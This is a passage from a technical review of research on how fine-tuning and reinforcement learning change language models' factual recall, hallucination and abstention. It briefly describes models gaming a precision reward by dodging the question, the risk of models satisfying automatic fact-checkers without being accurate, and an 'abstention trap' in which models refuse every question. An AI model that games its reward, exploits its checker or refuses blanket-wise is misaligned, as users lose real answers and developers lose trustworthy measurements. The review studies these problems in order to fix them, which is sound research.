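| All, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Without self-distillation, the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it forgot. Attention-only training still taught it to answer in the right format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training questions. But Kaplan and colleagues contradict themselves about this method. In one appendix, they write that training all the attention parameters isn't enough to prevent forgetting, although they are referring to the results above.

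They also tried both remedies on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies in which facts come up only incidentally. After training the model on 15,000 examples, they tested it on 229 factual questions that it had originally answered reliably. They also had a judge model compare the trained model's replies with reference replies for 200 instructions.

| Training | Replies preferred by the judge, epoch 4 | Factual accuracy, epoch 5 |
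| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The results point in the same direction as the controlled experiments, but the differences are small. The gap in factual accuracy between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is 13 questions, and the judge's figure for the same untrained model varied by 2 points between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning had the highest factual accuracy of any run, 86.9%, at the end of epoch 3. Stopping there would have protected these facts as well as either remedy did. But a developer who chose the epoch by the judge's preferences would have stopped at epoch 4, when factual accuracy had dropped to 80.3%.

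### Does the model stop attending to the name?

Dang and colleagues propose that new facts do harm by weakening the model's attention to the name in the question. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they measured the model's attention to a person's name as it began its answer, averaged over the layers where this attention is strongest. As they replaced more known facts of one type with unknown ones, accuracy and attention to the name fell together. Both fell faster if they also removed the remaining known facts of that type. KnownPatch, which ends the training with known facts, restored both.

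The researchers infer that the model ties new answers to the wording of the question rather than to the person. If it learns that one unfamiliar person studied dentistry, it may then give that answer for someone else when the question has the same form. Tasks that required reasoning about a fact gave some support for this. Training on unfamiliar people in one such task harmed performance on direct questions more than on other reasoning tasks. The direct questions also shared more wording with the training task, which contained about 70 to 73% of their tokens, compared with 59 to 62% for the other reasoning tasks.

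This evidence is correlational. Attention to the name might fall because the name no longer helps the model find the right answer, so the drop could be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. The finding also seems to conflict with a result from Zucchet and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on biographies. The attention patterns of those models barely changed while they forgot old facts.

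Differences in set-up may explain the conflict. The biography models had spent nearly all their training on linking names to attributes, whereas Dang and colleagues' model learned its invented people in one short stage after ordinary pretraining, so the attention that linked names to facts may have been easier to disturb. Dang and colleagues also used short questions as new data, with much the same wording for each type of fact. A model can reduce its loss on these by learning which answers usually follow the wording. Zucchet and colleagues kept training on biographies in varied wording, which makes that shortcut less useful. But neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

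Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment is stronger evidence about the cause. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model forgot as much as when they trained everything, so the damage doesn't require changes to the attention parameters. Attention patterns could still have shifted, because they also depend on the output of earlier feed-forward layers. One way to settle this would be to copy an undamaged model's attention patterns into a damaged one, as Zucchet and colleagues did in their study of the plateau. If the old answers came back, weakened attention would be a cause of the errors.

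Both kinds of damage may occur in Dang and colleagues' experiment. The 3,000 invented people share only 250 surnames, so each surname belongs to about 12 people, some from earlier training and some new. If the interference account is right, this overlap should cause forgetting even if attention to the names stayed the same.

### Losing a fact or failing to recall it

On the associative-memory account, an old fact can stay in the model's parameters after the model stops answering correctly. Learning about Bergadena adds to the memory without removing the link between Milan and Italy, but the model answers incorrectly because another country now scores higher than Italy.

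Failures of recall are common in released models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task were correct. They then asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it passed all four.

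By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When the models reasoned before answering, the share they failed to recall fell to 11 or 12%. Across the models built for reasoning, this step recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of those they apparently hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

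Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the tests. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed one of two tasks, with a passage of about 100 words to help, but it had to pass all four questions to count as knowing the fact. The passage may also have given away some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that a model couldn't guess from it. They tested finished models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning caused any of the failures.

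Evidence about facts that fail after fine-tuning is less direct. Dang and colleagues recovered many of these facts without training on them again, which is the best sign that the facts remain stored. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the interference they measured may disrupt recall without erasing knowledge.

How to repair a lost answer depends on whether the model still holds the fact. If it does, a developer may be able to restore the answer without finding the fact again, by ending training with a small set of other known facts or by letting the model reason before it answers. If the fact is gone, the developer has to train the model on it again or let the model look it up. To tell the two cases apart, a developer could apply Calderon and colleagues' passage test to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. If the model can still complete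 the passages, it probably doesn't need more training on those facts.

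## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples come from outside the model and their answers are usually true, but reinforcement learning with an outcome reward can teach a model false claims from its own reasoning, such as the earlier example that Mount Everest is in Arizona. Atmakuru and Goyal followed thousands of such claims from checkpoint to checkpoint, so their study gives unusually direct evidence of how further training affects individual errors.

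### How a right answer carries false claims with it

One model in the study correctly answered that Goat Island separates the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. In its reasoning, it first named the Bridal Veil Falls as one of the two largest, then corrected itself. It also wrote that people sometimes describe the island as part of the "Niagara National Forests", which don't exist, and it did not correct this error.

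The models were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for reasoning models. For each question, the model makes several attempts (eight in this study). Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. An attempt's advantage is the size and direction of this change. It applies to the whole attempt, so the training step that reinforces "Goat Island" also reinforces the mention of non-existent forests.

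In mathematics, a false start can be useful if it leads the model to a method that works. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that recalling a fact doesn't require discovering a method, so false starts bring little benefit. False starts are also common. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as a fact-checker, and it flagged 27% to 55% of the sentences in correct attempts as containing a false or unsupported claim, depending on the model being tested and the questions.

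### Following a false claim through training

The six models came from the Qwen3 and Olmo families and had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model separately on two question sets, QuALITY and TriviaQA, using 3,609 questions from each for training and another 1,000 for testing. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books. The models first went through continued pretraining on these texts and supervised fine-tuning, then answered the questions given only each text's title and author. For TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the finished models the developers had released.

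Atmakuru and Goyal saved the starting model and eight checkpoints at equal intervals over one epoch. For each training question that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, they picked a correct attempt at random. GPT-4.1-mini then extracted a false claim from that attempt, checking against the story for QuALITY and the web for TriviaQA. It turned the claim into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one of four options. This gave about 1,400 to 2,400 claims per model for QuALITY and 550 to 1,000 for TriviaQA.

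Their measure, the memorization score, compares how often the model picks the claim before and after training on it:

m(h) = [a(M_(p+1), h) + … + a(M_T, h)] / (T − p) − a(M_p, h)

Here h is the false claim, M_p is the last checkpoint before the model generated it, and M_T is the final checkpoint. The recall a is 1 for a checkpoint that picks the false claim and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose a model generates a claim between the third and fourth checkpoints. If the third doesn't pick the claim and four of the five later ones do, the score is 0.8. If the third also picks it, the score is −0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over all claims and expressed them in percentage points.

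Reinforcement learning might make a model favour all its false claims more, including those it never trained on. To control for this, the researchers extracted claims in the same way from correct attempts at the 1,000 test questions, using a different checkpoint for each group of 125. The models never trained on these questions, so no reward reinforced the claims.

### Accuracy rises while particular falsehoods take hold

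Recall of the rewarded claims rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for the controls. The score was positive for every model on both sets of questions, ranging from 3.2 to 6.9. The table gives the averages across the six models. Its last row covers another test, which used false claims from attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

| Source of the false claim | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
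| Training attempts with a right answer | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Test questions, never trained on | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Training attempts with a wrong answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

The last row is strong evidence that the reward is the cause, because those claims came from the same training run and differed mainly in the final answers that followed them. It also shows that, at least on TriviaQA, reinforcement learning can weaken a false claim that accompanies a wrong answer.

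The probability the models assigned to a rewarded claim, given the question, also jumped at the first checkpoint after the update and stayed higher. The control claims had no comparable jump.

Recall of the unrewarded claims can rise during training even when the control score is near zero. From the start of reinforcement learning to the end of the epoch, recall of the QuALITY control claims rose by 7.5 points on average, against 11.3 for the rewarded ones. The control score leaves out most of this rise because it came before the checkpoint that generated the control claims. Atmakuru and Goyal attribute the rise to sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favours. Part of it is probably selection, because a claim taken from a late checkpoint is likely to be one that this checkpoint favours. The 4.83 points are therefore best read as the effect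 of the reward beyond whatever sharpening does to false claims in general.

Between the start and the end of a second epoch of the same training, average accuracy on the test questions rose from 45.8% to 54.8% on QuALITY and from 61.8% to 65.0% on TriviaQA. Training reduced errors in final answers. The claims that became more entrenched were in the reasoning, so a developer who tracked only the share of right answers would miss them.

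Some of the false claims displaced correct answers. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA claims, 39 multiple-choice questions happened to include the truth among the options. The model picked the truth on 27 of these at first and on 15 after an epoch, while its choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it shows that rewarding a model for one right answer can make it get another wrong.

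The models also became less likely to reject the claims. Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", and models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often on average after training on the claim. For the controls, the average change was 0.07 points, though individual models moved by up to 5 points either way. For claims from wrong-answer attempts, models chose "None of the above" about 8 points more often after training. Choosing this option is closer to denying the claim than to saying "I don't know", though Atmakuru and Goyal call it abstention.

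### Retractions and further training don't undo the damage

To see whether retracting a false claim, for example by writing "no, wait", protects a model, the researchers extracted retracted and unretracted claims from TriviaQA attempts. The average scores were almost the same, at 3.8 for retracted claims and 3.9 for the rest, and no model showed a statistically significant difference. In a hand check, GPT-4.1-mini's labels were correct for 87% of the retracted claims and 91% of the others. If the mislabelled claims belonged in the other group, these errors would shrink any real difference by only about a fifth.

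The likely reason is that the training step makes the whole sequence more probable, including both the false claim and the retraction. When the model is later asked about the claim directly, it may repeat the claim without retracting it. In the study's tests, the model chose the retracted claim as its answer.

More of the same training didn't remove the errors either. Atmakuru and Goyal grouped the claims by when the model had generated them and continued training for a second epoch. In 77 of the 96 groups, recall at the end was at least as high as at the first checkpoint after its claims appeared. On average, it was about 2 points higher. The second epoch used the same questions and reward, which could have reinforced the claims again, so the result doesn't show that they would survive training on text that contradicts them.

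Penalizing drift from the starting model helped little. When the researchers repeated the training on QuALITY with a small Kullback–Leibler penalty, the average score fell by only 0.52 points, from 5.66 to 5.14. They tried only one weight, the commonly used 0.001, so a stronger penalty might protect the model better, though it would probably also slow the improvement in accuracy.

### Why hard questions may do the most harm

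The score was generally highest for claims from questions that the model rarely got right. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from how GRPO calculates the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one attempt in eight is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331, so the right attempt's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65. If six of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.433, and each right attempt's advantage is 0.25/0.433, or about 0.58. When a share p of the attempts is right, each right attempt's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), as *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) derives.

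| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Right attempt, without the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 |

(In the study, a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.2 instead of 0. If every wrong attempt has the right format, this doesn't change the advantages, because the formula removes any shift or change of scale in the rewards.)

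A false claim in the only right attempt at a hard question is therefore reinforced about 4.6 times as strongly as one in a right attempt at an easier question. Some of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the group's advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which removes the extra weight that GRPO puts on very easy and very hard questions, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

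But most of the difference would remain. Without the division, the right attempt at the hard question still gets 0.875 and the one at the easier question gets 0.25, a ratio of 3.5. Any method that compares a reward with the model's usual reward will reinforce rare successes most strongly. Atmakuru and Goyal repeated their experiments with PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward separately instead of using a group of attempts, and got scores close to GRPO's. They don't report whether hard questions also did the most harm under PPO.

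*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that GRPO makes the advantage of a right answer too small on extremely hard questions. If a model's true success rate is 1%, the exact formula would give a right attempt an advantage of about 9.9. But a group of eight attempts with one success has a measured success rate of 12.5%, so that attempt gets 2.65. The order in the table stays the same, since a lone success still gets a much larger push than each success in a group with six.

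By the same arithmetic, frequent repetition alone doesn't reinforce a false claim. If the claim appears in all eight attempts at the hard question, it gets one push of 2.65 and seven of −0.38, which cancel out. It gains only if it appears in a larger share of the right attempts than of the wrong ones. When only one attempt is right, this can easily happen by chance. QuALITY's questions have four options, so blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time. When a model is right once in eight attempts, that success may well be a guess with an invented justification, and it gets the largest push.

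Atmakuru and Goyal offer the advantage formula only as a possible explanation. Claims from hard questions might also start with lower recall, which could then rise further. Training with Dr. GRPO and comparing claims with the same starting recall would help separate the two explanations. If hard questions are the problem, a developer could leave them out when training on facts, although in mathematics they are often the most useful.

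### How much weight the study can bear

The main weakness is the multiple-choice test. On QuALITY, the models picked the false claim 55% to 78% of the time before reinforcement learning began, when chance would be 25%. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the other three options without seeing the story, so the false claim may often have been the most plausible. Often none of the options was true, because the claim concerned an event that never happens in the story. The level of recall is therefore nearly meaningless, but the change in recall held up when the researchers shuffled the options or, for two of the models, generated new ones. These variations moved scores by an average of about 0.15 points or less.

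Recall of the QuALITY controls also started about 6 points higher than recall of the rewarded claims, so it had less room to rise. On TriviaQA, the starting gap was under 2 points and recall was mostly below 50%, but the rewarded claims still gained 4 points more than the controls. A ceiling on recall therefore can't explain the whole effect.

GPT-4.1-mini produced the labels, but they seem reliable for TriviaQA. One of the researchers checked 200 of the claims it had marked as false and found that 98% were false. The researchers don't report the same check for QuALITY.

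It is less clear what the result means for a large commercial model, because the runs were short and the largest model had 30 billion parameters. A rise of 5 points also means that most claims didn't change the model's choice. But a long run involves far more attempts, each of which can contain several false claims, so small effects could add up. Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test whether users would see the reinforced claims in ordinary answers.

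The study is a recent preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to be less factual than the models they were built from, especially on SimpleQA, though DeepSeek-R1 is an exception. We would expect this if reinforcement learning taught models their own errors, but finished models differ in too many ways to establish a cause from the comparison.

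Some researchers have tried adding a reward for factual reasoning steps, as in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). Atmakuru and Goyal doubt that this is simple when the reasoning contains many claims that the model later retracts. Penalising every false statement might protect the model's factual accuracy, but it could discourage the exploration that helps with mathematics.

### Fewer refusals of unanswerable questions

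Rewarding the final answer can also strengthen a model's tendency to guess. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. They counted any answer other than "I don't know" as a hallucination.

Many of the study's questions were competition problems with some information removed. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. The altered version omits that the integers start with 1. In the study's example, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that there are 18 integers and answers 37, but 7, 21 and 40 fit the altered problem equally well.

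Song and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on about 40,000 competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. However, in ordinary training all the problems were solvable, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This gave the models the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

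Refusals fell substantially for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems from UMWP before training and 8% afterwards, a relative fall of 73%. The paper gives both figures in its text only for this case, although its abstract reports falls of more than 80%. After training, refusal rates for the four models on the three tests were all at most 9%, except for one of 16%.

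At the start, the models already answered most of the unanswerable questions, with average refusal rates between 0% and 20%, and training removed much of the restraint they had. Yin, Sha and colleagues, in *The Reasoning Trap*, found a related effect in models that can call external tools. As reinforcement learning strengthened a model's reasoning, it hallucinated tool use more often when it had no tools or only irrelevant ones. Both results suggest that hallucination can spread beyond questions of fact.

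### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues tested a remedy that still rewards only the final answer but changes some of the questions. They replaced part of the training data with problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered to have no definite answer. For these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table gives refusal rates after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

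| Model | Word problems (UMWP) | Factual questions (SelfAware) | Altered competition problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Three of the models ended up refusing far more often than before reinforcement learning. The two instruction-tuned models often reached their new refusal rate within 50 steps. A habit of guessing therefore seems much easier to change than a gap in knowledge.

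The right share of unanswerable problems depended on the model. A share of 1% had little effect, and the small mathematics model needed 30% before its refusal rate rose to about 90%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on solvable problems. When half the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. At 10%, each model lost an average of 2 to 4 points across five mathematics tests. The largest losses, up to 10 points, were on a test with only 40 problems.

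Some of this loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked samples of o3-mini's alterations and judged about 87% to be correct. Many of the other altered problems were presumably still solvable, so the training rewarded the model for giving up on them.

Practice on mathematics also made the models refuse more factual questions, and Song and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The evidence doesn't establish this, because all the factual questions in their tests were unanswerable. A model that refused every factual question would score 100%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. The study measured accuracy only on mathematics, where a model could refuse many problems without losing accuracy if it would have got them wrong anyway. To tell better judgement from blanket refusal, the researchers would need to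 test the models on factual questions they could answer before training.

The altered training also leaves the reasoning unchecked. In the blackboard illustration, the model trained on unanswerable problems correctly ends with "I don't know", but the reason it gives is that infinitely many combinations fit, when only four do. A reward for the final answer would reinforce that false claim along with the refusal.

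## Training designed to reduce hallucinations

Further training reduces hallucinations most when it directly rewards factual accuracy or honest abstention. In studies of such training, false claims or wrong answers often fell by half or more. Rewarding true claims usually led models to make more of them as well, whereas rewarding abstention mostly led models to decline questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly.

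### Preferring the more factual answer

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several short biographies of each person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a small fact-checking model compared them with the person's Wikipedia article. Each biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring biography in each pair more probable relative to the lower-scoring one.

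Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, this training cut Llama-2 7B's false claims from 5.2 to 2.0 per biography and raised its correct claims from 12.2 to 17.1. The people in the test were not in the training data, so the model can't have learned facts about them there. It presumably learned to state the facts in which it had higher confidence.

Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, asked a model it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. False claims fell to 2.1, but correct claims also fell, to 11.3. Like SelfCheckGPT, this method gives consistent answers high scores even when they are false.

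*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual training for following instructions often makes a model state more false facts, partly because the training examples contain knowledge that is new to the model. Its method accounts for factuality in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The resulting model gave more factual answers and still followed instructions.

DPO treats a whole answer as better or worse, so a false sentence in the preferred answer can become more probable along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by training only on the correct sentences of preferred answers and the incorrect sentences of rejected ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one.

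### Rewarding true claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make long answers more factual. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 prompts, then trained it on about 4,000 more prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

To check an answer, they used a method called VeriScore. A language model extracts the claims, a program searches Google for evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. This originally took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, but the researchers reduced it to under five seconds by running many steps at once. The reward for an answer was

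reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. (An answer in the wrong format gets −1.)

The reward includes the relevance term because a model can raise its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, without answering the question. In an early run, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The next table shows the results for different rewards, averaged over six tests. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

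| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
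| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail gave the best factual scores, but people liked the resulting answers least. Chen and colleagues chose the reward for precision and relevance for their main model. That model made about half as many unsupported claims as the original model and 23% more supported ones, so its answers didn't become less informative. Its answers also grew longer early in reinforcement learning, though that stage started from a fine-tuned version that gave less detail than the original model.

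The averages combine different kinds of improvement. On LongFact, a test that asks for several paragraphs about a topic, precision rose from 60% to 79%, almost entirely because the model left out unsupported claims. The number of supported claims barely changed (36.8 to 37.2). On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. On biographies, more than half of the claims were still unsupported after training.

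Simpler training had more side effects. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims by a quarter. Adding DPO raised precision to 67.8%, close to the result of reinforcement learning, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Checking the reasoning

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also titled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), rewarded the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. They trained on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. A checking model scored each sentence of reasoning 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Li and Ng added the average score to the reward for a right answer.

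They also adjusted the attempt's advantage, A, for individual sentences. A contradicted sentence in an above-average attempt gets −A, so it becomes less likely even if the final answer is right. A supported sentence in a below-average attempt, where A is negative, also gets −A, so it becomes more likely.

This targets the problem that Atmakuru and Goyal found, in which a right answer reinforces the false claims before it. But it would probably miss the invented "Niagara National Forests" in their example, because passages about Niagara might not contradict a place that doesn't exist, and a sentence that scores 0 keeps the advantage of the whole attempt.

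Li and Ng also point out that an outcome reward can't correct an error that the model makes every time. If all attempts give the same wrong answer, they all get the same reward, and there is nothing for the training to reinforce. Scoring the reasoning can separate such attempts. (Li and Ng claim that it always provides a signal, but under their own formula there is still none if the total rewards are equal.)

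With Li and Ng's method, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick the true answer from two, accuracy rose from 48% to 83% as right choices replaced wrong ones. Li and Ng don't report abstentions on the other two tests, so some of the gains there could come from the model declining to answer more often.

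Training started from a base model, and 48% is about what guessing would give on HaluEval, so part of the gain may come from learning to follow instructions. Ordinary GRPO on the same data is a better comparison. It did worse on HaluEval throughout training and produced outputs of similar length. Results on HaluEval improved with up to 2,000 factual training questions but were mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000.

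*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers generally reduces hallucination when supervised fine-tuning comes first. Li and Ng's claim that outcome rewards cause hallucinations in reasoning models generally may therefore be too broad.

### Can the checkers be trusted?

A model trained against an automatic checker may learn to satisfy the checker rather than to be accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They did not have people check their model's answers because of the cost, which Min and colleagues had put at about $4 per answer in 2023. However, they note that they used different models for training and evaluation. Llama-3.3-70B checked claims during training, and the models from the original VeriScore checked them in the final tests. Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance during training, and GPT-4o judged it in the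 final tests.

This makes it less likely that the model exploited the quirks of one checker. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and search the web in the same way, so they probably share some mistakes. A true claim that is hard to find online would count as unsupported in both, and training would discourage the model from making it.

Tian and colleagues had human raters check Llama-1's answers against Wikipedia. The raters judged 58% of the claims in biographies correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% after factuality training. For medical questions, the figures were 66% and 84%. These ratings confirmed the improvement. The automatic checker had found a similar gain for biographies but overstated the gain for medical questions by about half, at 27 points compared with the raters' 18.

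*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several checkers, which should make the faults of any one of them matter less. Such faults are also less of a problem for short questions with known answers, because the checker only has to compare the model's answer with a reference.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Rewarding a model for true claims does little to encourage it to abstain. In Chen and colleagues' formula, an answer with no claims scores zero for precision, the same as an answer with only false claims. Guessing therefore doesn't lower a model's score, even when it has learned nothing about the subject.

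Three recent papers used GRPO to reward models directly for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed reward. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the reward depended on whether the model could currently answer the question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), it depended on how often the model had previously answered the question correctly.

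| Reward scheme | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jha and colleagues, medical questions | 1 | −1 | Fixed, from −0.5 to 0.3 |
| Gao and colleagues, if any attempt is right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gao and colleagues, if no attempt is right | – | −1 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | Varies, higher for harder questions |

If a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and a fixed r for abstaining, then answering with a probability p of being right gives an average reward of p − (1 − p). This is higher than the reward for abstaining when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. The threshold is 25% for r = −0.5, 50% for r = 0 and 65% for r = 0.3.

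Jha and colleagues tested this on four-option medical exam questions, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. At r = −0.5, neither of their two models abstained, as we would expect, since even a blind guess is right 25% of the time. At r = 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

Offering the untrained model the extra option had already reduced wrong answers to 27.3% and right answers to 65.4%. Training then lowered each by about 17 percentage points. This is still better than abstaining at random, which would have lost more than two right answers for every error avoided. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures could be off by as much as ten points.

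The smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 78% of questions when the reward for abstaining, r, was 0, and on all of them when r was 0.3. Always abstaining wasn't clearly the best strategy even at r = 0.3. At r = 0, the model got 15% of questions right and 6% wrong. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, the same responses would have averaged 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.32, slightly more than the 0.3 from always abstaining.

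On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite didn't learn to abstain. It had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does. Wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34% because the model got better at mathematics, with right answers rising from 46% to 66%. When the researchers first fine-tuned Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell to 26%, but right answers also fell, to 35%.

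### Avoiding total silence

Gao and colleagues explain why a fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain every time. Early in training, the groups of attempts that contain an abstention often contain no right answers. In these groups, abstaining becomes more likely whenever it earns more than a wrong answer. How much more it earns hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single right answer would get. Once every attempt abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. They call this the "abstention trap".

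One training method rewards abstention only if none of the model's attempts at a question is right. If any attempt is right, abstaining receives the same penalty as a wrong answer. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the ordinary outcome reward, so the model keeps trying to answer. In the second stage, all of them use the abstention reward.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. Abstentions rose from 6.0% to 40.6%, and right answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. The rise in abstentions was therefore about nine tenths as large as the fall in wrong answers. A fixed reward of 0 for abstaining led to fewer wrong answers (11.5%) but also fewer right ones (34.9%).

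KARL maintains accuracy compared with the untrained model, as Gao and colleagues say, but training the same model with the ordinary outcome reward raised right answers to 56.3%, with 43.7% wrong. KARL produced about 14 points fewer right answers than that version and 27 points fewer wrong ones. The ordinary reward also corrected errors on biomedical questions that the model hadn't trained on, raising right answers from 55.8% to 66.0%. KARL reached 57.7% on those questions, but with only 9.5% wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to long answers, which can be partly right.

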